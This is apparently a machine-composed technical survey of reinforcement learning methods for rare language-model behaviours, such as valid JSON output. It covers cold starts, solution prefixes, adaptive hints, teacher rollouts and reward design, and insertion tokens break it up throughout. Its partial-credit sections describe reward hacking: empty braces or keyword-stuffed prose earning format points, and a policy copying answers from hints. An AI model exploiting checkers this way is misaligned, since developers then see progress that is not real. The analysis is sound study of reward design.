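In the proof, one high-reward output is hidden among a vast number of others. The algorithm may sample from the starting model or any other model it can reach by changing the parameters, but nearly all of those models also give the hidden output a very low probability. The algorithm can either search through parameter settings until it finds one that favours the output, which takes a number of tries exponential in $d$, or sample from the starting model until the output appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples.

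This result is stronger than the earlier ones about vanishing gradients because it covers any learning rule that gets its information from samples. It also separates the number of outputs that must be generated from the number that must be scored. Foster and colleagues show that good coverage isn't necessary to keep the number of scored outputs low. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many outputs from the starting model but needs few scores overall, and in its first phase it requests a score only when a pair of outputs provides new information. This is valuable when a person or a slow proof checker does the scoring. It helps less when scoring is easy and most of the time and compute goes into generating the outputs.

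The assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real language models. The policies have a simple form, equivalent to training only a model's last layer. The proof uses a single prompt, so it can't account for the kind of transfer that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed. It also describes the worst case, in which nothing about the other outputs makes the hidden one easier to find. The algorithm learns about outputs only by sampling them, so the bound doesn't apply to a developer who writes an example and trains the model on it.

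Foster and colleagues also show that an algorithm can need less computation if it can return to a partly written output and explore from there. Under further assumptions, the computation needed then depends on coverage of individual tokens instead of whole outputs. Suppose a correct output has 16 tokens, and the model chooses each one half the time. The whole output has a probability of 1 in 65,536, but an algorithm that returns to a correct partial output has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the next token right on each try. This would help with long solutions made of moderately likely steps, but not with the JSON example, where nearly all the difficulty is in one token.

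### What pass@k can predict before a run

Bansal and colleagues suggest pass@k as a low-compute test of whether reinforcement learning will work. On both GSM8K and MATH, the copies of their model with a higher pass@k before training generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards. This doesn't show that pass@k predicts how much a model will learn, because a model that starts higher can finish higher without having learned more, as the 4-billion-parameter model did. The copies also came from only three pretraining runs by the same researchers, so the relationship may not carry over to other models.

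A forecast of what training can teach should use samples drawn under training conditions. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Those settings suit a comparison of finished models, but they hide rare behaviours. At a temperature of 0.6, an opening brace with a probability of 1 in 10,000 drops to about 1 in 4.6 million, and the 95% cut-off then removes it. Pass@k would be zero at any k, even though a training run at temperature 1 would occasionally sample the brace. The prompts should also match those used in training. Bansal and colleagues gave their untrained copies eight worked examples because the copies couldn't reliably follow instructions without them, and a model may do much worse on the bare prompts used in training.

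The checker also has to test for the behaviour the developer wants. A model may have a high pass@k for naming the year the University of Bologna was founded but never write the year as JSON. Averages can also mislead. An average pass@16 of 50% could mean that every problem has a success rate of about 4% per attempt, in which case nearly every problem can contribute to training. It could also mean that half the problems are easy and the rest impossible, in which case the model learns nothing from the impossible half and may have little left to learn from the easy half.

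A score of zero is the hardest result to interpret, because a small test can miss a behaviour that a long run would sample. The model scored zero on the Manufactoria puzzles at k = 128, but still learned to solve them through staged training. Unlike a fixed k, the count of successful groups takes the size of the run into account, but it still gives only a probability of success. For example, the failed and successful runs at 4 billion tokens began from the same copy of the model, with the same pass@k.

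## Ways to make the behaviour appear in the rollouts

If a behaviour is too rare for the model to learn during a run, the developer has to raise its rate by some means other than the reward. The usual choices are to train on examples first, add help to the prompt, put another model's outputs into the group of rollouts, or include easier versions of the task. These methods differ in what the developer has to supply, and some involve off-policy training.

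### Cold start

A cold start raises a low base rate quickly because SFT updates, unlike reinforcement learning updates, don't get smaller when a behaviour is rare. In the two-behaviour model used earlier, SFT takes about 7 units of training time to raise a behaviour from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and reinforcement learning takes about 10,000. Going from one in ten to 99% takes a similar time with either method, 106 units for SFT and 121 for reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore stop SFT early, once most groups contain the behaviour. At a rate of one in ten, 81% of groups of 16 contain it, compared with 0.16% at one in 10,000.

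DeepSeek trained one model with a cold start and another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without one. It skipped SFT for R1-Zero on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Correct answers were not rare at the start. If every problem had a success rate of 15.6%, 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer.

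The model's reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore began with a cold start, fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of long worked solutions in a conversational style. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that this stage was also meant to avoid instability early in reinforcement learning. Neither account describes the cold start rescuing a run that earned no reward. The cold start made a readable style common. A reward for correct answers could not have done this, because it is the same for readable and unreadable reasoning.

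Three more stages followed. The first was reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, and ran SFT again. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with learned reward models for human preferences in the final 400 steps. A developer can only build training data from a model's own correct samples if the model already succeeds fairly often. For a behaviour that appears in one in 10,000 samples, collecting 1,000 examples would take about 10 million samples, almost twice as many as in the whole DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.

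SFT also raises the probability of everything else in the examples. If every example puts the JSON on one line, the model learns that layout as well as the braces, and later rollouts will rarely contain any other layout that could be rewarded. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in a blog post, report that SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts helped on a graph puzzle, but warn that it biases later reinforcement learning towards the kind of solution in the SFT data. Bansal and colleagues saw some narrowing of this kind when GRPO followed SFT.

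Correct solutions can still be poor training examples. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, compares three kinds of SFT data for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on mathematics problems the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The data were human solutions, solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reasoning that the Qwen3 model wrote after reading the start of a Gemini solution. The model's own reasoning worked best of the three, but in many cases the model did better without any SFT, especially when it had several attempts per problem. A finished solution is short and leaves out the exploration that a reasoning model needs to write down. After SFT on human solutions, the model had memorised much of the training data and was a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

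A policy trained on flawed examples can also learn their errors. Phan and colleagues ran a simulation in which hard problems draw on eight types of difficult decision, and they deliberately included reference solutions that were always wrong on three of those types. A policy trained to imitate these solutions scored only 12.8% on hard test problems.

### Small cold starts for problems just out of reach

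A cold start can be very small if the developer chooses the examples carefully. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that uses only about 60 teacher solutions over three rounds. Each round first samples up to 256 answers to each training problem, with three different random seeds, and records how many attempts the model needs to solve it. The method then picks ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve within 256, in both cases as close as possible to the cut-off. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20 problems for a short SFT stage. Finally, the method runs GRPO on a range of difficulty that includes hard problems but also enough solvable ones to produce mixed groups.

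The researchers tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counted across all five models, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. This is a much better balance than Wu and colleagues found for ProRL, which lost more problems than it gained.

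Some of these figures should be treated with caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports 86 problems unsolved before training, but its own percentages imply about 53. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning had the higher pass@256 on two of the three tests. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of choosing problems by difficulty. Finding suitable problems can also take 768 attempts per problem in each round, more than three times as many as Yue and colleagues used per problem in their whole training run.

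### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A developer can also raise $p$ without training, by changing the prompt. Suppose the model produces valid JSON once in 10,000 outputs when given the bare Bologna prompt, and one time in five when three questions with JSON answers are placed in front of it. The goal is for the model to produce JSON without these examples, so the developer has to remove them at some point.

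The simplest way is to sample with the examples in the prompts, keep the outputs that pass the checker, then delete the examples from the prompts and run SFT on what remains. Collecting 1,000 valid outputs takes about 5,000 samples instead of 10 million, and nobody has to write the outputs. The best SFT data in the anonymous submission came from a similar procedure, with the start of a solution in the prompt instead of worked examples.

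It is tempting to skip the SFT stage and feed these rollouts straight into reinforcement learning on the bare prompt. But this is off-policy training, even though the same model wrote every rollout. The update needs samples from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, the model's distribution given the bare prompt $x$. With the help $h$ in the prompt, the samples come from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h)$, which favours different outputs. To recover the correct gradient, one has to weight each rollout by an importance ratio, the probability of the output without the help divided by its probability with it:

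$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,h)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,h)}\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

In the example, JSON appears 2,000 times as often with the help, but the average ratio for a JSON output is 1/2,000. The two factors cancel, so the expected push towards JSON is the same as without the help. The developer gets many tiny pushes instead of rare large ones, which makes the updates steadier but doesn't make the behaviour grow faster on average.

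To speed up learning, a method has to depart from this formula. It can leave out the ratio, so that each valid output gets full weight, much as in SFT. The update then no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward, and it may reinforce outputs that only make sense given the help. Or the method can keep the help in the prompt during the update, which makes the training on-policy again. Training then directly improves only the model's behaviour with the help, and the improvement may not carry over to the bare prompt.

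### Solution prefixes

Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) keeps the help in the prompt during the update. The anonymous submission proposed this method, as did *POPE*, a later version by Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026). They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems.

More training doesn't necessarily close this gap. In the typical run shown in *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the share of problems that the model couldn't solve in 16 attempts fell and then rose, while the share it solved on every attempt kept growing. After step 150, the model failed on some problems it could solve before training. The researchers attribute this to ray interference, in which problems that already earn rewards dominate the updates and hinder learning on the others.

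Qu and colleagues reproduced the effect with two problems, one easy and one hard. When they trained on the hard problem alone, the model often got no reward until it succeeded by luck, and then it learned quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model soon mastered it but stagnated on the hard one. A closely related easy problem interfered less, but the model still needed many more steps to solve the hard problem than it did without the easy one.

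POPE adds the beginning of a correct solution to the prompt and tells the model to build on it. In the anonymous version, the researchers split each solution at natural breaks, such as the end of a step, and looked for the shortest beginning that let the starting model succeed in about 30% of 16 attempts. If no beginning was enough, they picked one at random. Half of the training prompts included this help, and the other half did not.

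The training is useful only if what the model learns transfers to the prompt without the partial solution. The researchers noticed that a model given part of a solution often restates it before continuing. Training on such a rollout also teaches the model how to continue from that point, which helps if it later gets there unaided. They argue that backtracking and reconsidering earlier steps make rollouts with and without the partial solution more likely to reach the same points. They therefore expect the method to work best with models that follow instructions well and reason at length, so it may suit a base model poorly.

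A model trained with POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition problems from 2025, the best reported scores were 58% on a single attempt and 83% within 16, compared with 48% and 77% for the starting model. The benefit depends on how much of the solution each prompt contains. When every prompt contained the first quarter, the number of unsolved problems fell no faster than in ordinary training. The researchers suspect that this made some problems much too easy, which brought the interference back. POPE also requires a solution to each hard problem, and finding the right beginning takes many extra samples.

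Qu and colleagues also tried to make the model explore more without giving it any solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Adding an entropy bonus or loosening the upper clipping limit didn't make more problems solvable, and both changes made the model's predictions increasingly random. Objectives that reward pass@k instead of pass@1 did worse as $k$ increased. These results agree with what Razin and colleagues found for a much smaller model.

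### Hints that grow and fade

POPE fixes the amount of help before training, but a model may need less help as it improves. Phan and colleagues' RGPO adjusts the hints during training. It divides each reference solution into $N$ equal pieces and makes a first pass through the data without hints. If the model gets no correct answer to a problem in one pass, the next pass reveals one more piece. If it gets at least one, the next pass hides a piece. With $K$ unguided rollouts per problem, the hints tend to shrink once the success rate is above $1-2^{-1/K}$, which is about 16% for $K = 4$.

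RGPO runs ordinary reinforcement learning on rollouts generated without a hint. It also generates answers with a hint in the prompt, and keeps one only if it earns a higher reward than every answer generated without the hint for the same problem. It then runs SFT on the answers it keeps, with the hint removed from the prompt and no importance ratio. The ratio would shrink the update on these answers, because the model would rarely have written them from the bare prompt.

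If $s$ is the success rate with a hint and $K_g$ the number of guided rollouts, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}.$$

With $p = 1/1000$, $s = 0.3$ and four rollouts of each kind, this is 76%, compared with 0.8% for eight unguided rollouts. Phan and colleagues also prove, for their model with two possible responses, that the expected training time grows only with $\log(1/p_0)$, while for GRPO it grows at least as fast as $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the initial success rate. The proof assumes that a model given a strong enough hint succeeds at some minimum rate, however small $p_0$ is. This is plausible when the hint contains most of the solution, but not when the model can't follow the hint at all.

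In the simulation with flawed solutions, RGPO solved 99.5% of the hard test problems without hints, whereas GRPO solved none. RGPO kept an average of only 7.4 guided answers per run, which was enough because the same difficult decisions recur in many problems. Without the rule that a guided answer has to beat the unguided ones, RGPO did no better than direct imitation.

Too much help can stop the model from learning anything useful. When the researchers always included the full solution in the prompt and trained on that prompt, the simulated policy learned to copy the final answer. Without the solution, its accuracy fell to 1%, the level of chance. In a similar test, a real model that handles images and text earned high training rewards with answers only a few tokens long, but did poorly without hints.

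### Rollouts from another model

A developer can also add a successful answer written by a stronger model to the group. Suppose the group for the Bologna prompt contains 15 prose answers from the model being trained and one JSON answer from the stronger model. The rewards now differ, so the JSON answer, as the only success, gets a large advantage.

Whether the model learns from the JSON answer depends on the importance ratio. For each token $y_t$ it is

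$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\mu$ is the teacher's distribution. If the teacher writes the opening brace with a probability of 0.99 and the model with a probability of 0.0001, the ratio is about 0.0001. The push on the brace's logit is $\rho_t\,(1-\pi_\theta)\,A$, or roughly 0.0001 times the advantage. A token to which the model already gives a probability of one half gets a push about 2,500 times as large. The update therefore concentrates on tokens the model already knows and almost ignores the one it lacks.

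The ratio for a whole output is even smaller, because it is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each ratio in a 1,000-token solution is 0.9, the product is about $10^{-46}$.

One way around this is to treat the teacher's answer as if the model had written it, by putting the model's own earlier probability in the denominator. The ratio then starts at 1, and the brace gets nearly the full push of SFT. But GRPO's clipping now becomes a constraint. For an output with a positive advantage, the objective uses

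$$\min(\rho_t,\; 1+\varepsilon)\,A,$$

so the gradient on a token vanishes once its probability has grown by a factor of more than $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before this happens, while the brace can rise only from 0.0001 to 0.00012. At that pace, it would take 38 batches containing the teacher's answer to bring the brace to one in ten. The limit isn't strict, since a single large step can overshoot it.

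DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. In the example, this would cut the number of batches from 38 to 3. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low limit removes the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable. Qu and colleagues propose that the instability arises because a single step on a rare success makes the model less confident in its usual tokens without properly teaching it the new ones. On their account, this makes its outputs more random, and the effect builds up over the run.

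Even when the update raises the probability of the opening brace by almost nothing, it still penalises the prose answers in the group, and the probability they lose goes mostly to other prose openings. Training on the group can therefore change the model noticeably without teaching it to write JSON.

LUFFY, a 2025 method, mixes in reasoning from another source and reshapes the weights to avoid rigid imitation, as Phan and colleagues describe it. For example, the function $\rho/(\rho+0.1)$ reshapes weights this way by giving small ratios relatively more influence. In the brace example, it would reduce the 2,500-fold difference in push to about 68-fold. CHORD adds SFT on expert data to the reinforcement learning objective, with a weight that changes during training. BREAD inserts only the beginning of an expert solution and lets the model write several continuations, which keeps most of each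 rollout on-policy.

Phan and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematics tests and on three tests of other knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.1 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| LUFFY | 18.6 | 25.3 |
| CHORD | 21.1 | 25.8 |
| BREAD | 20.6 | 28.8 |
| RGPO | 26.8 | 32.2 |

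LUFFY and CHORD, which train on complete solutions the model didn't write, lowered scores on the other tests. RGPO and BREAD, where the model writes most or all of the text it learns from, did not. The comparison covers one small model, and the researchers who ran it had designed the method that scored best, so it is weak evidence about how LUFFY would do with a stronger model or better settings.

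### Easier versions of the task

Prefixes and teacher rollouts both require a known solution. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) examines what a developer can do without one. Its task is a search puzzle on a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead outwards from a central node. The model gets a list of the connections and has to give the path from the centre to a particular end point. In the hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, there are ten branches and each path has ten nodes. The model has to follow a branch to its end and, if that isn't the target, go back and try another.

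They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for up to 1,000 iterations or 24 hours, in groups of five rollouts. It never produced a correct path in the hard version, and four reinforcement learning methods all ended with a success rate of zero:

- Dr. GRPO rewards only the final answer, so groups of failures gave it nothing to learn from.
- VinePPO scores each step of the reasoning by the change in the model's estimated chance of success. It estimates this chance by letting the model finish the solution several times from that point. Since every attempt failed, the chance was zero before and after each step, and so was every step's score.
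- Rewarding Progress works in a similar way but uses a different model, called a prover, to finish the solutions.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one correct answer in several attempts, which should encourage variety. It puts large negative weights on failures when nearly everything fails, and the model began repeating the same characters.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained VinePPO and Rewarding Progress for about five times as long as the other methods, and gave Rewarding Progress better provers, one of which solved about 85% of the hard puzzles. With that prover, about 60% of the steps had a non-zero score, but the model still learned nothing and often produced repetitive text. They believe the prover was too different from the model, because a step that a strong prover can build on may be useless to a weaker model. All four methods did succeed on small graphs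 with three branches and paths of three nodes, where the model was right about 20% of the time before training.

Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard Degree-10-Path-10 graphs, with no change to the algorithm, once the training data included an equal number of easier Degree-5-Path-5 graphs. A model trained only on the easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, which suggests that it had learned a search method that also works on larger graphs.

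Two other kinds of easy puzzle didn't help. With Degree-2-Path-5 graphs, the model learned to look at only two branches before answering, which is enough when there are two but not when there are ten. In Degree-5-Path-2 graphs, the target is next to the centre, so the model learned to look up the connection in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. When the researchers mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the model learned all of them. A developer who can't tell which easier tasks will help can therefore include every kind available, although this result comes from one puzzle and one small model.

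Qu and colleagues found evidence of the opposite in their mathematics experiments. They combined 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts rose faster at first but levelled off lower. The result was worse still when the model solved the added problems about 60% of the time. The findings probably differ because small and large graphs need the same search procedure, while two mathematics problems may need quite different ideas. Easier tasks mainly add interference unless they reward something the hard task also needs, as in the puzzle rooms of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where success on one rule strengthened the others.

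### A proof that simple examples can be necessary

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that, in one setting, reinforcement learning works only if the data include simple examples. Their task has two separate chains of $n$ nodes each. The model gets all the links and a starting node, and has to name the last node of that node's chain. It can write out intermediate nodes, and its answer is the first end node it writes. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An example is simple if the starting node is close to the end of its chain.

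If a fixed share $c$ of the examples start within a constant number of steps from the end, the model learns to move one node forward at each step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This takes training time at most of the order of $n^2/(c\,\epsilon^2)$, and the method it learns works from any starting node. If instead every example requires at least a fixed fraction of $n$ steps, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged until the training time is of the order of $\epsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$ for some constant $\kappa > 0$, which for long chains is longer than any real run could last.

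The proof depends on what happens when the model makes a mistake. Sometimes it jumps to a distant node, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the chance of at least one such jump and $S$ the chance of success without one, the total chance of success is

$$(1-h)\,S + \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

If the model has a 10% chance of jumping at each step, it gets through 5 steps without a jump 59% of the time, but through 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. On long chains, a coin toss therefore decides nearly every reward, and moving forward more reliably hardly changes the reward.

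Here the model is right about half the time, whereas in the graph puzzle of Prakash and Buvanesh it earned no reward at all. Most groups therefore contain both successes and failures, and the rewards vary as much as they can. But the rewards are almost unrelated to the steps the model should learn. Larger groups wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes exact gradients. Mixed rewards in most groups are therefore not enough to show that the model is learning the intended behaviour.

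The theorem covers only a very simple model, a one-layer Transformer that has no softmax in its attention and starts with a slight preference for moving forward. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. Training only on the hardest systems, with a complexity of 15, led to 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that complexity. Training on an even mix of complexities from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%. A mix that stopped at 10 still led to 91.6%, though the model had never trained on complexity 15. Training only on very simple systems failed. Since the model trained only on the hardest systems still reached 52.9%, the lack of simple examples in practice slowed or limited learning but did not prevent it.

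### What each method requires

The methods a developer can use depend mostly on what they have available, and the table lists what each method needs. Training on easier tasks requires no solutions and stays fully on-policy, but some behaviours, such as writing an opening brace, have no easier version.

| Method | Demonstrations | Teacher model | Prompt that raises $p$ | Tasks graded by difficulty |
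|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Yes, thousands for DeepSeek-R1 | Optional | No | No |
| Repeated small cold starts | Yes, about 20 per round | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instructions or worked examples, later removed | None or a few | No | Yes | No |
| POPE | A solution to each hard problem | Optional | Yes | No |
| RGPO | A reference solution to each problem | No | Yes | No |
| Rollouts from another model | Yes | Usually | No | No |
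| Easier tasks | No | No | No | Yes |

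## Teaching a base model to produce valid structured output

A single missing comma makes a JSON text unreadable to a parser, the program that turns the text into data. Valid output can therefore be very rare even if a base model usually gets each part of the format right. An output with one missing comma earns the same reward as a paragraph of prose.

### Every part has to be right at once

Suppose a developer wants five fields for each university: name, city, country, founding year and number of students. A schema lists these fields and the type of value each one takes, in a machine-readable format. If the model gets each field right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the whole output is valid with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$. The table compares this with a weaker model.

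| Chance per field | Chance that all five are right | Groups of 16 with at least one valid output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.032% | 0.51% |

The model in the second row produces each field a third as often as the first model, but it produces a valid output only 1/243 as often. The first model can start learning straight away, while the second would produce a valid output in about one group in 200.

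Multiplying the success rates of separate fields assumes that the fields are independent, which is a simplification. A model that has opened a brace and written one field correctly is more likely to write the next one correctly too. In the extreme case, a model writes perfect JSON 20% of the time and prose the rest of the time, so each field is right 20% of the time, and so is the whole output. Valid output can also be rarer than the product of the field rates, for example if nearly every output contains one mistake, each time in a different field. Counting complete valid outputs is therefore more reliable than multiplying the field rates.

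Real schemas can be far more complicated. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 of them for *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, with an average of nearly 17 levels of nesting. On a subset of their tests, a parser couldn't read 8% of GPT-4o's outputs, 23% of LLaMA-3.2 3B's and 36% of MiniCPM-3 4B's. Newer models have replaced all three, but the causes of these failures are not specific to them. In one test, the model has to copy a string full of quotation marks and backslashes into a field. JSON requires a backslash before each of these characters, and a missing one can make the entire output invalid. GPT-4o passed that test only 37% of the time.

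### Answers the checker can't read

Many checkers parse the output first and then look for the answer in a particular field, so a correct answer in the wrong format earns nothing. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), which trains a model to convert several kinds of media into structured text, explicitly builds this rule into its reward. The reward is zero if the output doesn't decode or lacks its main content. Otherwise it is the product of a score for form and a score for content.

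Suppose a model knows the University of Bologna's founding year 90% of the time but writes JSON only 1% of the time. If the two are independent, a checker with a gate reports an accuracy of 0.9%. If training raises the rate of JSON to 99% and teaches the model no history, the reported accuracy rises to 89%. Anyone who saw only these two figures would conclude that the model had learned the answer. The gate also delays real learning about the content, because a prose answer gets the same reward whether its year is right or wrong.

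Lu and colleagues report a test of tool calling, in which a model has to request a function with the right arguments. LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 0.39% when it had to write simple calls as JSON that matched a schema, and 65% when it used the official tool-calling format. It could evidently choose the right function and arguments most of the time, so the low score came almost entirely from the format.

A researcher can separate the two causes by scoring the same outputs with a strict checker and a tolerant one, much as Wu and colleagues did with ProRL's puzzle answers.

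### Base models and prompt templates

How often a base model follows a format depends on its family and on the prompt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 base models without worked examples, so that examples couldn't influence the reasoning. The models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses, but with enough samples they also produced correct solutions in the right format.

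Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, ran into the same difficulty a year later. They started from base models for Qwen2.5 but from instruction-tuned models for Llama, because the Llama base models didn't reliably follow the format that the rollouts needed. They later used a Llama base model, but only after supervised fine-tuning had taught it the format. They also trained only on problems that a model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. Such a filter keeps training groups informative, but if the checker can't read unformatted answers, the filter also discards problems that the model can solve but whose answers it can't format.

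The template around a question can affect accuracy more than the size of the model does. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks, always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
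| Qwen's own mathematics template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The Llama and DeepSeek models, by contrast, answered more questions when they had a suitable template. No single template suits all base models, so a developer should test several before starting a run.

Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning under three of these prompts, leaving out the worked examples. With a suitable set of questions, all three runs ended at about 40%, although the run with DeepSeek's template gained about 32 percentage points and the run with the bare question gained about 7. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's template, which was mismatched to the model, had destroyed an ability that training then rebuilt. Rebuilding it took a broad set of questions, and the run levelled off lower with a narrow one.

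### Rewards for the format

A strict penalty for missing formatting can harm a base model's training. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained base models on mathematics problems and gave −1 to any output that didn't put its final answer inside a box command, even if the answer was correct. Llama-3.1-8B soon wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but it too got worse later in training. When the reward depended only on correctness, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

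Zeng and colleagues explain that the penalty falls on many correct attempts. The table uses a hypothetical group of 16 outputs in which only four have a box, but a tolerant checker can find the answer in the other 12. It shows the advantages under three rules, without division by the standard deviation. The strict rule gives 1 for a correct boxed answer, 0 for a wrong boxed one and −1 for anything without a box.

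| Output | Number in group | Strict rule | Answer only | Answer plus 0.2 for the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, boxed | 1 | 1.69 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Right, no box | 6 | −0.31 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Wrong, boxed | 3 | 0.69 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| Wrong, no box | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.49 |

Under the strict rule, the update reinforces three wrong answers and discourages six right ones. A small bonus for boxed answers still encourages the model to use the box, but keeps the reward for every right answer above that for every wrong one. This approach requires a checker that can read answers outside the box, which is easy for a number at the end of a solution and harder for five fields scattered through a paragraph.

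If the checker can't read unformatted answers, a separate format reward still helps when the task is difficult. Suppose a model uses the right format 5% of the time and answers correctly 10% of the time. A checker that rewards only correct answers in the right format will reward 0.5% of outputs, and 8% of groups of 16 will contain a success. Adding a separate format reward raises the share of groups with a rewarded output to 56%. The model can then learn the format first and the answers afterwards. But if the model produces an opening brace in only one output in 10,000, the format reward will be just as rare.

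A format reward can also hide a failure, as it did in an early run by Bansal and colleagues, so developers should log it separately from the task reward.

### Partial credit and how a model can exploit it

A checker can also give credit for each correct part. With five fields, the reward might be the share of fields that are right. Let $q_i$ be the chance that field $i$ is right and $z_i$ its log-odds. If the fields are independent, the expected gradients with respect to $z_i$ under the two kinds of reward are

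$$\text{all or nothing: } (1-q_i)\prod_{j=1}^{5} q_j, \qquad \text{per field: } \tfrac{1}{5}\,q_i(1-q_i).$$

When every field has a 0.2 chance of being right, the gradient is 0.00026 with the all-or-nothing reward and 0.032 with partial credit, which is 125 times as large. At a 0.6 chance, partial credit makes the gradient only about 1.5 times as large. Partial credit therefore matters most early in training, while complete successes are rare.

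Recent systems give partial credit in different ways. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives 1 for JSON that satisfies the schema, 0.5 for valid JSON with a missing key or a wrong data type, and 0 for everything else. *SVGFaith* (2026) ranks outputs in seven tiers, from text that breaks off without a usable result to a strictly valid one. Outputs in the same tier still get different rewards according to their structure, repetition and length, so the model can learn from a group even if none of the outputs is valid. All such schemes need some outputs to be closer to the goal than others. If all 16 outputs in a group are prose, ranking them by length won't teach the model to produce JSON.

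Every intermediate reward also lets a model earn something without doing the task. Empty braces are valid JSON with missing keys, so they would earn 0.5 under the rule in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. A model that rarely completes the schema could learn to write empty braces every time. Every output in a group would then earn the same format reward, and the model would learn nothing more from it. The training procedure limits this risk by withdrawing its auxiliary rewards before the last phase, which uses only the main reward.

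The risk grows when the checker looks for signs of the format instead of parsing the output. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON with a sum of five rewards. One checks whether the required key names occur in the output, and another gives points for a code block and for the word "json". Taken as written, these rules don't prevent a model from learning JSON, because a valid object with all its keys scores higher than an imitation. But an unparseable paragraph that mentions the right words in a code block still gets 1.4 of a possible 2.9 points.

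A safer rule compares the parsed keys with the expected ones. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) does this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of keys the two sets share by the number of distinct keys across both. If the schema requires "name" and "founded" and the model outputs "name" and "year", the index is one third. Extra keys lower the index, so a model can't gain by listing every plausible key. The framework also uses a language model to judge content, because rewards for form can't distinguish a well-founded value from generic filler that passes the schema check.

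### Reinforcement learning against a schema

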